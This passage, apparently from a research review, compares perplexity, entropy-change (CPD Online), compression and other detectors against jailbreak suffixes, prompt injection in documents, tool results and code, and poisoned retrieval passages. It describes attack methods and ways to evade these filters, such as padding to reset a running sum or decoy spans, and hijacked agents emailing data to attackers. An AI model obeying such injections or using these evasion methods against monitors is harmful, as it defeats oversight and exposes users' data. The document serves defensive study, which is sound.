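Most attackers cannot search for suffixes directly on a commercial model, so they need suffixes found on an open model to transfer. The filter does not seem to prevent this. Boreiko and colleagues took GCG and PRS suffixes adapted to their filter on Llama-2-7B and tried them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and three large open models. The suffixes often worked, even those found under strict thresholds. Llama-3.1-405B resisted best of these models. A fine-tuned version of the same base model without safety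 training resisted much less, so the difference came from safety training rather than model size.

Results on newer models are mixed, and the tests used no filter. When the attacker had six tries, the logit-gap suffixes succeeded on 92.7% of requests to Mistral-7B, though none of them came from a Mistral model. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, the best suffix succeeded on 50.4% of requests and the opener alone on 41.5%, but suffixes from the Llama and Gemma families did worse than the opener. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model also from 2025, the suffixes succeeded on 5.4% of requests and the opener on 4.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

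Fluency did not help the suffixes on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model resisted them on its own, so a perplexity filter would have had almost nothing to stop. But the test used only ready-made suffixes. The logit-gap search cannot run on such a model because it needs the scores of all possible next tokens, and commercial services reveal a few at most. When the researchers limited the search to the top 20 scores, its first choice of token matched that of the full search on at most 18% of prompts. GASP needs only the model's replies, and Basani and Zhang report success rates of 47% on GPT-4o and 59% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now well behind current ones.

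Forcing attackers to write readable text may make their attacks easier to train against, a benefit that success rates do not measure. Liao and Sun studied gibberish suffixes partly because safety training does not easily fix them. Such strings almost never occur in real conversations, and there are too many to train on. Fluent suffixes are closer to text that a developer can collect. *Logit-Gap Steering* fine-tuned two Qwen models to resist four of its suffixes, then tested them on four others. The new suffixes worked on only 1.5% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter model, a fresh search found none that worked, and the model refused just 1.7% of harmless requests. On the half-billion-parameter model, the new suffixes still worked 63.8% of the time. This is one training run at each size, so it does not establish that larger models can learn to resist fluent suffixes in general. If they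 can, a perplexity filter would complement safety training by blocking the gibberish that training handles badly.

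## Attacks written in ordinary language, and instructions hidden in documents

A fluent suffix is still text that a search added to a request, and a strict filter may catch part of it. Many jailbreaks have no such suffix. Instead, the attacker puts the request inside a story, gives the model a persona with no rules, argues that the answer would serve a good cause, or rewords the question. People often write stories and arguments, so language models predict such text well and its surprisal is ordinary. The harm lies in the content of the request, which surprisal does not measure.

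*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines a semantic jailbreak as a prompt whose perplexity is in the range of ordinary text and which contains no short stretch whose removal would make it harmless. The first condition defeats whole-prompt scoring, and the second means that a windowed filter has no particular stretch to flag.

### An audit of public jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defenses, five that process single prompts and one that monitors conversations. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They scored perplexity in a sliding window of ten tokens and tried five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of these records, although 346 were successful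 jailbreaks.

The 3,000 records repeat the same 100 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be. Zero detections in 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. Granite 4.1 accounts for about 260 of the 346 successful attacks. It complied with 56 of the 100 prompts when it had no defense, while four of the other models refused all of them. A separate heuristic based on token ratios filtered 803 records, which may be why the average success rate was slightly lower with the defense (11.5%) than without it (13.3%).

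Pratap and colleagues read the result as "a deployment failure rather than a design failure". Alon and Kamfonas had already reported that their method missed human-written jailbreaks, so anyone who relies on perplexity to stop role-play attacks is using it outside its stated scope. The definition of a semantic jailbreak also makes a low detection rate likely. The audit's new findings are that such prompts are easy to collect and still work on some 2026 models. Pratap and colleagues also argue that no threshold could work, because the attacks score at or below the harmless range. This claim has less support, because they did not measure the filter's false alarms on harmless prompts.

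An attacker can also spread a request over several messages that are each harmless alone. In one audit, DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts, but 75.7% of its four-turn conversations ended in a jailbreak, even with a conversation monitor running. The audit did not test perplexity on these conversations, but a filter that scores each message separately would be scoring only ordinary questions.

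### Replacing words instead of adding them

*LatentBreak* automates rewording. The attack starts from a harmful request and goes through it word by word. For each word, GPT-4o-mini suggests up to 20 replacements. The attack then measures how the target model represents each altered prompt internally, as a vector $z$ taken from one of its layers, and computes the distance

$$d = \lVert z - \mu \rVert_2$$

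where $\mu$ is the average vector for 128 harmless prompts. It keeps a replacement only if the distance shrinks and GPT-4o-mini judges that the request still means the same. After each pass, it tries the prompt on the target, and it stops at the first success or after 30 passes. The idea is that the model refuses prompts whose vectors lie in a harmful region, so the attack moves the prompt out of that region while keeping its meaning.

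The attack is not designed to lower perplexity, but its prompts remain fluent because the replacements are near-synonyms. On most models, the prompts are only 6% to 33% longer than the original request. The test used the sliding-window filter described above, with a ten-token window and a false positive rate set to 0.5%. The table gives success rates before and after filtering, and includes PRS, the template-and-suffix attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, for comparison.

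| Target model | LatentBreak, before | LatentBreak, after | Template and suffix, before | Template and suffix, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.5% | 71.1% | 88.1% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 74.8% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.3% | 23.9% | 91.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.7% | 8.2% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 13 models, the filter lowered LatentBreak's success rate by 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points. But rewording works less well against models with strong safety training, as the Llama rows show. The attack also contributed little to some of the successes, since Vicuna complied with 34% of the requests as originally worded. And an attacker needs access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial services do not provide.

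Windowed filters sometimes block readable text. PAIR and the related attack TAP use one language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until another complies. On Vicuna-13B, the same filter cut PAIR's success rate from 66.0% to 18.9% and TAP's from 70.0% to 14.5%. *LatentBreak* attributes this to local spikes in perplexity in the wordy prompts, which are more than five times as long as the original requests. Longer prompts also have more windows, which probably explains part of the drop. By contrast, Boreiko and colleagues' word-pair filter caught almost no PAIR prompts. Whether a filter stops this kind of rewording therefore depends heavily on its settings, and one that does may also block many long, harmless prompts.

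### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is harder still to filter. A jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse, but an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email, so a plain sentence can be enough. An assistant may also have to read text messages, contracts and error logs, and a threshold that lets all of these through will also let through almost any sentence in plain English.

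Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, tested perplexity detection against prompt injection on seven language tasks. Their attack appends three things to the text the model has to process: a fake answer to the user's task, a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and a new task. With GPT-4 as the target, the attack's average score on the new task was about 0.75 out of 1. For detection, they computed perplexity with Llama 2 13B and set a separate threshold for each task, using 100 clean texts and allowing at most 1% false positives.

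| User's task | Attacks missed, whole text | Attacks missed, windowed | False positives, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 77% | 40% | 4% |
| Natural language inference | 83% | 57% | 1% |
| Summarization | 97% | 75% | 2% |
| Sentiment analysis | 100% | 94% | 3% |
| Grammar correction | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Hate speech detection | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Spam detection | 100% | 99% | 2% |

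Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to the quality of the altered text, which remains good enough to have low perplexity. This doesn't explain why the miss rate varies so much between tasks under the same attack. The variation probably comes from differences in the clean texts. The two tasks with the best detection use mostly edited prose, whereas the three with the worst use learners' English, social media posts and text messages. These clean texts contain errors and slang, which raise the threshold far above the perplexity of a well-formed instruction.

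Known-answer detection, which tests how the text affects a model, worked much better here. The operator gives a model the suspect text along with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the key is missing from the reply, the text has probably overridden the instruction. This method missed 0% to 12% of the same attacks, with no false positives on six of the seven tasks and a 7% false positive rate on the other. It was less reliable against simpler injections, and missed up to 86% of one type.

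*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the clearest comparison of readable and unreadable injections. Google planted instructions in emails to make Gemini 1.5 reveal a user's passport number. The Beam Search attack adds random-looking tokens, while TAP and Actor Critic produce natural language. At a false positive rate of 1%, a perplexity filter caught 75% of the Beam Search injections against the Flash model and 68.75% of those against Pro. It caught none of the natural-language injections against either model. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with the filter in place.

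Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of injections, and the success rates suggest that such training can stop many of the attacks a perplexity filter would catch. Beam Search's success rate fell from 74.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 with planted emails, and from 98.6% to zero with planted calendar events. TAP's fell from 99.8% to 53.6% with emails, but only from 100% to 94.6% with calendar events. Other differences between the models may explain some of the change. The results still weaken the case for adding a filter to catch gibberish, since training worked better against gibberish than against readable text.

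Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested a filter on the results that tools return to an agent. They used 100 cases in which the injected instruction tells the agent to use a tool the user did not ask for, for example to make a payment. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the tool results with plain injections, so the filter's detection rate of 0% on those follows from the setup. When they added GCG strings to the instructions, it detected 65%. They then replaced GCG with the left-to-right AutoDAN search by Zhu and colleagues, and detection fell to 1%. Success rates with the filter in place were as follows:

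| Injection | Vicuna-7B agent | Llama 3 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 56% | 9% |
| With a GCG string | 24% | 22% |
| With a fluent string | 76% | 61% |

Against this filter, a plain instruction works better on the Vicuna agent than the same instruction with a GCG string added. Adding a GCG string helps only on the Llama agent, which is more resistant, and a fluent string works better on both agents. Finding that fluent string requires full access to the agent's model and to the filter. A stricter threshold might have stopped more attacks, but Zhan and colleagues did not measure how any of the defenses affect normal use.

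The same split appears when an attacker writes a tool's description to make an agent choose that tool over others. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) compares descriptions optimized token by token with descriptions optimized as whole sentences, and reports that windowed perplexity gives notably different results for the two. It attributes the difference to readability, which token-level optimization can damage.

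A defense can check whether each passage is relevant instead of relying on fluency. *MINE* (2026), a defense based on mutual information (a measure of how much knowing one thing helps predict another) and the variance of text embeddings, includes a relevance filter that checks each span. In one test, an attacker with full knowledge of the method planted two passages on the document's topic, one at each end. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on the standard documents and 23.2% on a long-context version. These are good results against an informed attacker, but they come from a single attack designed by the defense's developers.

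### Comparing like with like in source code

Source code has the same problem as mixed documents, because a variable name is normally harder to predict than an English comment. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each piece of code only with others of its kind. The tool parses a file and extracts the places where an attacker can hide text for a coding assistant: comments, text strings, names, and blocks of code loosely connected to the main program. A first layer looks for known attack phrases and odd characters, and a second uses surprisal.

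For each extracted span, the second layer computes the average of the highest surprisals, the highest average in any short window, and the largest jump between neighbouring tokens. It then standardizes each value:

$$Z_h(n) = \frac{h(n) - \mu_{h,t}}{\sigma_{h,t} + \epsilon}$$

where $h(n)$ is the value for span $n$, $\mu_{h,t}$ and $\sigma_{h,t}$ are the mean and standard deviation for clean spans of the same type $t$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose clean comments average 4 nats with a standard deviation of 1, and clean names average 7 with a standard deviation of 2. A value of 8 nats is then four standard deviations above normal for a comment but only half of one for a name.

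A third layer handles triggers that look natural, such as a misleading variable name. It measures how much each token's surprisal changes when the surrounding code is removed, and selects a limited number of spans where the change is large. It then replaces each selected span with something neutral and checks how much a small local model's prediction changes. As with known-answer detection, the final decision depends on the text's effect on a model, and surprisal only determines which spans get this slower test.

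CodeSentinel had an average F1 score of 0.80 over six kinds of attack, while DePA, a detector that computes perplexity line by line, scored 0.51. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of flags that are correct. After the attacker optimized against DePA, DePA's score fell from 0.50 to 0.23, while CodeSentinel's fell from 0.81 to 0.72 on the same attacks.

Cheng and colleagues also designed three attacks against CodeSentinel itself. The first adds 20 harmless spans with high surprisal, which crowd the real trigger out of the third layer's limited selection. This lowered CodeSentinel's score from 0.82 to 0.74. The second places identical copies of the trigger throughout the code, so the rest still work when the tool neutralizes one. This lowered the score to 0.62. The third rewrites the code around the trigger to make it less surprising, which lowered the score to 0.66. Cheng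 and colleagues call these F1 scores in their text but label them AUROC in the table. AUROC seems more likely, since they report an AUROC of 0.82 elsewhere.

Decoys raise the surprisal of harmless code rather than making the trigger look normal, as a fluent attack does. This takes the attacker almost no effort. An operator could test more spans, but each test takes time. Cleaning also damages harmless code. On one set of programming problems, the pass rate fell by 6.2 percentage points after CodeSentinel processed the input.

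### Passages planted in retrieval databases

Many systems search a database for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add passages to the database can plant false information without giving the model any instructions. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) builds each planted passage from two parts. The first gets the passage retrieved for a chosen question, and the second, written by GPT-4, supports a false answer. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from one standard collection.

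In the simpler version of the attack, the first part of the passage is the question itself. In the other version, a search optimizes that part to match the question in the retrieval system. *PoisonedRAG* reports that perplexity doesn't separate either version well from clean passages, and that the optimized version is only slightly easier to detect. Half of an optimized passage is fluent prose, which lowers its average perplexity. The measurement is doubtful, however, because the "model" the paper names for computing perplexity is a tokenizer, which assigns no probabilities.

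Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, repeated the test with GPT-2, setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean passages.

| Planted passages | AUROC | Missed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*'s own, with the question in front | 0.773 | 100% |
| The same, without the question | 0.729 | 100% |
| New ones from the same template, on medicine | 0.993 | 6.2% |

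In the first two rows, the planted passages usually have higher perplexity than the clean ones, but none is as high as the top 1% of clean passages. Judging by the last row alone, perplexity would seem to nearly solve the problem. Kumar and Sahaym attribute the difference to the database and to the model that wrote the passages, so a good result on one set of planted text is weak evidence about another. They also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defenses against this kind of attack did not report a false positive rate at the threshold used.

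Even the medical passages became hard to detect once Kumar and Sahaym padded them with clean prose. When they shuffled the words of the padding, the filter caught every passage again. Length and vocabulary were the same, so the coherence of the padding must have lowered the average. Windowed scoring would reduce this dilution but would not help with passages like *PoisonedRAG*'s own if they are fluent throughout.

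Operators can score passages before anyone asks a question, which avoids a delay for users. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) does this with Llama 2 for every text in the database. Kumar and Sahaym's filter scored passages at the time of the query and took about half a second per question on an ordinary processor. Neither method measures whether a passage is true. Some attacks present the false answer as a correction or a recent update, and a genuine update may well have higher perplexity than the false one because it contains new names and figures.

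## Looking for a change in uncertainty inside the prompt

Even an adversarial suffix that reads well starts at a specific point in the prompt. The text before that point is an ordinary request, and a search program chose every token after it. A detector can look for this switch instead of measuring how improbable the text is. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, ICML 2026) presents CPD (change-point detection) Online, which looks for the switch by tracking the model's uncertainty at each token. The method targets only suffixes added to a user's request, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave instructions injected into documents to future work.

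### Entropy and surprisal

Surprisal depends on the token that actually appeared. CPD Online uses next-token entropy, which depends only on the model's prediction before the token appears:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so the entropy is the expected surprisal under the model's distribution. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. The entropy is only 0.56 nats, but if one of the ten unlikely tokens appears, its surprisal is 4.6 nats. Now suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens. The entropy is 4.6 nats, and so is the surprisal of whichever token appears. The token that appears therefore contributes the same amount to perplexity in both cases, even though the entropy is much lower in the first.

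An odd token doesn't change the entropy at its own position, and it can raise the entropy at later positions only if it makes the rest of the text harder to predict. A lone typo should therefore affect an entropy score less than a surprisal score.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect entropy to be higher in fluent suffixes because the attacker has more plausible tokens to choose from when the model's prediction is uncertain. *AutoDAN* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a left-to-right search that chooses for fluency where one word is much more likely than the rest, and for the jailbreak goal only where many words are about equally likely. Since the jailbreak goal mainly affects the choice at uncertain positions, it is plausible, though not certain, that the resulting suffixes contain more of them.

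### From entropies to an alarm

CPD Online takes its baseline from the system prompt, which stays the same for every user of a service. It computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median, $\hat\mu_0$. For the spread, it uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from $\hat\mu_0$:

$$\hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_i\,|H_i - \hat\mu_0|$$

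The constant makes $\hat\sigma_0$ equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A few extreme tokens in the system prompt hardly affect either median.

The detector then reads the user's message from left to right. It standardizes each entropy and adds it to a running sum that can't go below zero:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

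The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The constant $k$, called the slack, makes the sum grow more slowly, and the main results use $k = 0$. This rule is CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard statistical test that Page published in 1954. The detector estimates that the suffix starts at the token after the last one where the sum was zero.

In the following invented example, the baseline is 2 nats, the spread is 1 nat, the threshold is 4, and the suffix starts at token 6.

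| Token | Entropy (nats) | Standardized | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The alarm goes off at token 9. The last zero before it is at token 5, so the estimated start is token 6, which is correct. The highest entropy in the table is at token 2, in the harmless part, and a threshold on single values would have flagged that token first.

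Real thresholds are much higher. On Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues plot their results with a threshold of 43.9. Starting from zero, a 20-token suffix reaches it only if its entropies average 2.2 spreads above the baseline. A five-token suffix would need an average of 8.8. With the baseline in the example, that means 10.8 nats per token, which exceeds the maximum possible entropy for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $\ln 32{,}000$ or 10.4 nats. CPD Online is therefore better suited to long suffixes.

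Long harmless prompts can cause false alarms because, with no slack, the sum can rise by chance. If the standardized entropies were independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum would reach 43.9 at some point in half of all harmless prompts of about 1,500 tokens. A slack of 0.5 would almost eliminate these false alarms, but it made detection worse on all six models in the study, and with it CPD Online performed worse than windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models.

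### Results on prompts matched for perplexity

The benchmark has 1,012 attacks per model: 200 from GCG, 200 from Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST and 200 from AutoDAN-HGA, a version of the template-evolving attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues added 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a multilingual set of questions and half from a set of general instructions. They chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexity distribution of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. They set the thresholds on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing.

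| Model | Plain perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed, F1 | Best windowed, AUROC | CPD Online, F1 | CPD Online, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

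The matching guarantees that plain perplexity does no better than guessing, so the first column doesn't show how it would do on ordinary traffic. Half the prompts are attacks, so a detector that flags everything would have an F1 score of 0.67. Relative to that baseline, CPD Online has a substantial lead on Llama-2-7B but none on Vicuna-7B.

The running sum improves detection more than the switch from surprisal to entropy does. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same sum to surprisal on Llama-2-7B, they got an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. Without the sum, flagging a prompt by its single highest value gave 0.73 for surprisal and 0.70 for entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline, which they say surprisal lacks. It isn't obvious why surprisal would lack one, since the model also assigns a surprisal to each token of the system prompt.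 On this evidence, an operator who already logs surprisals could get most of the benefit by keeping a running sum of them.

Prompt length may explain part of the result. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the two groups on perplexity but don't describe matching them on length, and a running sum can grow larger in a longer prompt. They also tried a slack of −0.5, which adds half a unit at every token regardless of entropy. This raised F1 on all six models to between 0.81 and 0.86. A comparison with a detector that only counts tokens would show how much of the separation comes from length.

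CPD Online has a clear advantage when harmless text is hard to predict. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. A windowed filter, set to the threshold that gave its best F1 score, flagged 99% of the harmless prompts. CPD Online flagged 18% of them and caught 84% of the attacks.

### Where the alarms fall, and attacks left out of tuning

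On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that CPD Online flagged were attacks where the alarm came inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were harmless prompts, so no attack triggered an alarm before its suffix. For windowed perplexity, the share with an alarm inside the suffix ranged from 17.0% to 46.3%, depending on the window length.

Part of this gap comes from how the two scores work. A 15-token window that starts two tokens before the suffix counts as a miss, although it would lead a reviewer to the right place. CPD Online needs many tokens to reach its threshold, so its alarms come late. Alshaalan and Rodrigues count where the alarm goes off but don't report how far the estimated start is from the true one. That distance matters more to an operator who wants to cut out the suffix.

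Together with an F1 of 0.82, the 79.6% implies that CPD Online caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. In a separate test on a smaller set, also matched for perplexity, it caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues thought a false-alarm rate of about one in ten was already too high. The rate on ordinary traffic may be lower, because these harmless prompts are unusually difficult, but it would have to be measured before anyone could block prompts on this signal alone.

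The running sum rises abruptly after a GCG suffix begins. With AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, it climbs slowly and varies more from prompt to prompt, so a detector that triggers only at a high total is more likely to miss these fluent suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues show this in plots but don't give a detection rate for each attack family.

They also tested how well the threshold carries over to new attacks by setting it without one attack family and then testing on that family. CPD Online lost its lead, with an average F1 of 0.47 across the five families and six models, compared with 0.48 for windowed perplexity. Much of the fall from about 0.8 occurs because each family has only 100 to 312 attacks, so the same number of false alarms lowers F1 more. The comparison favors windowed perplexity, since it uses whichever window length worked best on each held-out family. With the slack at −0.5, CPD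 Online is slightly ahead again, at 0.51.

Another detector measures the model's uncertainty at the start of the reply. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed that a model usually has one or two likely first tokens when it answers a harmless prompt, and more when it answers a jailbreak. They trained a classifier on the surprisals of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions. On Llama 2, the classifier caught every prompt from the template-evolving AutoDAN and flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts. A perplexity filter caught none of the AutoDAN prompts. On Vicuna, the classifier flagged about 12% of harmless prompts. Unlike CPD Online, it also needs examples of successful attacks to train on.

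CPD Online got an F1 of 0.98 on the attack data that Candogan and colleagues released, compared with 0.90 for the classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, who ran the test, treat this only as a supporting result. The detector scored 0.82 on their own benchmark, so F1 depends at least as much on the choice of prompts as on the method.

### Deciding when to call a larger classifier

A false positive rate of 20% is tolerable if a flag only triggers a closer look. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore tested CPD Online as a gate for LLaMA Guard, a language model that Meta trained to judge whether a prompt is safe. The gate adds almost no computation because it reuses probabilities that the chatbot's model has already computed. LLaMA Guard takes about half a second per prompt on an H100 GPU, so the service calls it only when the highest value of the running sum exceeds a gating threshold, and treats all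 other prompts as harmless.

The test used 17,297 prompts, including 724 suffix attacks. At the thresholds with the best F1, the gate saved 22.3% of calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 16.7% of calls to the second. For the first version, this saved about 35 minutes out of 2.6 hours of GPU time. A higher threshold saved 42.2% and 33.8% of calls, but the first version then caught 82% of the attacks instead of 85%, missing roughly 20 more. Precision rose from 77% to 81%, because the gate also held back some harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. With thresholds also chosen for the best F1, windowed perplexity saved at most 18.2% of calls.

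Alshaalan and Rodrigues say the 17 to 22% saving comes "without weakening protection". That holds for this stream of prompts, where every attack has a suffix. LLaMA Guard judges meaning, so it can also catch harmful requests that are worded plainly or placed inside a story. CPD Online was never meant to catch these, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that harmful requests without a suffix have entropies similar to those of the system prompt. If CPD Online decided which prompts LLaMA Guard checks, many of these requests would never reach LLaMA Guard. An operator would be giving up part of the protection against the most common jailbreaks in exchange for the saving.

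The gate also gives an attacker a way around LLaMA Guard. A suffix that jailbreaks the chatbot would otherwise have to fool the classifier too, but now it can keep the running sum low so that the prompt never reaches the classifier. An operator can avoid both problems by sending every prompt to a classifier that takes little compute and judges the prompt's meaning, and using the entropy score only to add prompts to the queue for the more compute-intensive check.

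### An attacker who optimizes against the running sum

Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test an attacker who knows about CPD Online. Some of their GCG suffixes target LLaMA Guard, and the fluent attacks aim for low perplexity, but none of the searches includes the entropy score. They acknowledge that attackers may try to design suffixes with smaller entropy shifts. The attacker's problem has the same form as the one Boreiko and colleagues solved for their word-pair filter:

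$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_t W_t(s) < h$$

An attacker with a copy of the model can compute everything here except the baseline and the threshold. The attacker has little need to know those two values, since lower entropy always makes detection less likely.

The sum resets at zero instead of going negative, so padding in front of the suffix can't offset later increases, although it would lower the perplexity of the whole prompt. Padding inside the suffix can lower the sum. In the example above, the sum is 3.1 after token 8, and two tokens from the middle of a famous phrase, with an entropy of 0.4 nats each, would bring it back to zero. The attacker could then continue the suffix without setting off the alarm. Whether a suffix interrupted this way would still jailbreak the model is an open question.

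Evasion would plausibly be difficult if fluent searches depend on uncertain positions, because a limit on entropy would remove the tokens they rely on most. But CPD Online does not use surprisal, so the attacker could instead choose unlikely tokens at positions where the model is confident. A second threshold on windowed perplexity would restrict this, since the attacker would have to satisfy both limits.

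Similar detectors have done poorly against attacks designed to evade them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, each set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. When they added the detector's score to the GCG objective, detection fell to zero for all four on Vicuna-7B and to between 0% and 28% on Llama-2-7B. CPD Online was not among the four, but until someone runs this test on it, its published results apply only to attackers who don't know it is there. A detector's developers can easily run such a test. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) includes one for its own detector, with an attacker who has the detector's parameters and threshold.

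### Whether the signal exists in newer models

The six models in the CPD Online study were already old when it appeared. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and the largest model has 14 billion parameters. The method also assumes that a suffix raises entropy, but a suffix that does so in one model may not in another.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, estimated what Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B would each predict if processing stopped at an intermediate layer, and measured whether the entropy of that prediction tended to rise or fall across the prompt. This trend separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, but harmful prompts had a more downward trend in Llama and Qwen3 and a more upward one in Gemma. At the final layer, which CPD Online uses, the AUROC for Gemma fell to 0.46.

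Their harmful prompts were requests from standard test collections, without optimized suffixes, so the result doesn't directly test CPD Online. But it shows that an operator can't assume which way entropy will change. CPD Online's sum grows only when entropy is above the baseline, so it would miss a suffix that lowered entropy. A second sum that tracks decreases would catch such suffixes but cause more false alarms.

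The trends also depended on which harmless prompts Nikolenko and colleagues used for comparison. When the harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, the average AUROC dropped below 0.5 on all three models. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together more than whether it is harmful. They also caution that larger models and models that reason before answering may behave differently.

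## Compression-based novelty scores for agent trajectories

An AI agent that obeys a hidden instruction usually does so by calling a tool, such as an email client or a database. Most agent software logs these calls, so a defender can look for unusual behavior in the log instead of examining the wording of the instruction. The full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called the agent's trajectory. A compression score measures how much of a new trajectory is missing from the logs of earlier, harmless runs. Computing the score requires no attack examples or GPU. Security researchers have used such scores on network traffic and system logs for about twenty years, but hardly ever on language models.

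### From normal logs to a score

The operator joins the logs of harmless runs into one file $B$ and compresses it. To score a new run $x$, the operator appends it to the file, compresses the result and subtracts:

$$C(x \mid B) = C(Bx) - C(B)$$

where $C$ is the compressed length in bytes. The difference is the conditional compressed length of the run, and it is small when gzip can point back to the normal logs for most of the run. gzip's fixed header and checksum appear in both terms, so they cancel.

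Wang, Han and Fang (2011) give a small example in *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression*. They join four normal sequences, 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1235, and gzip compresses them to 30 bytes. Appending another 1234 adds no bytes to the compressed size, appending 1237 adds one, and appending 32145 adds five.

For an invented example closer to an agent, take a baseline of 15 runs in which an agent looks up customer records and emails summaries to colleagues. Each run is 2,000 bytes long, and together they compress to 2,500 bytes. Three new runs, also of 2,000 bytes each, might score as follows:

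| New run | Compressed alone | Extra bytes after the baseline | Extra bytes / raw length | Extra bytes / compressed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 120 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Harmless but unfamiliar task | 950 | 900 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Hijacked, using familiar commands | 710 | 150 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

In the hijacked run, the agent looks up a record as usual and emails the summary to the attacker. Only the address is new, so the run scores almost the same as the routine one. Any threshold low enough to catch this theft would also flag the harmless new task.

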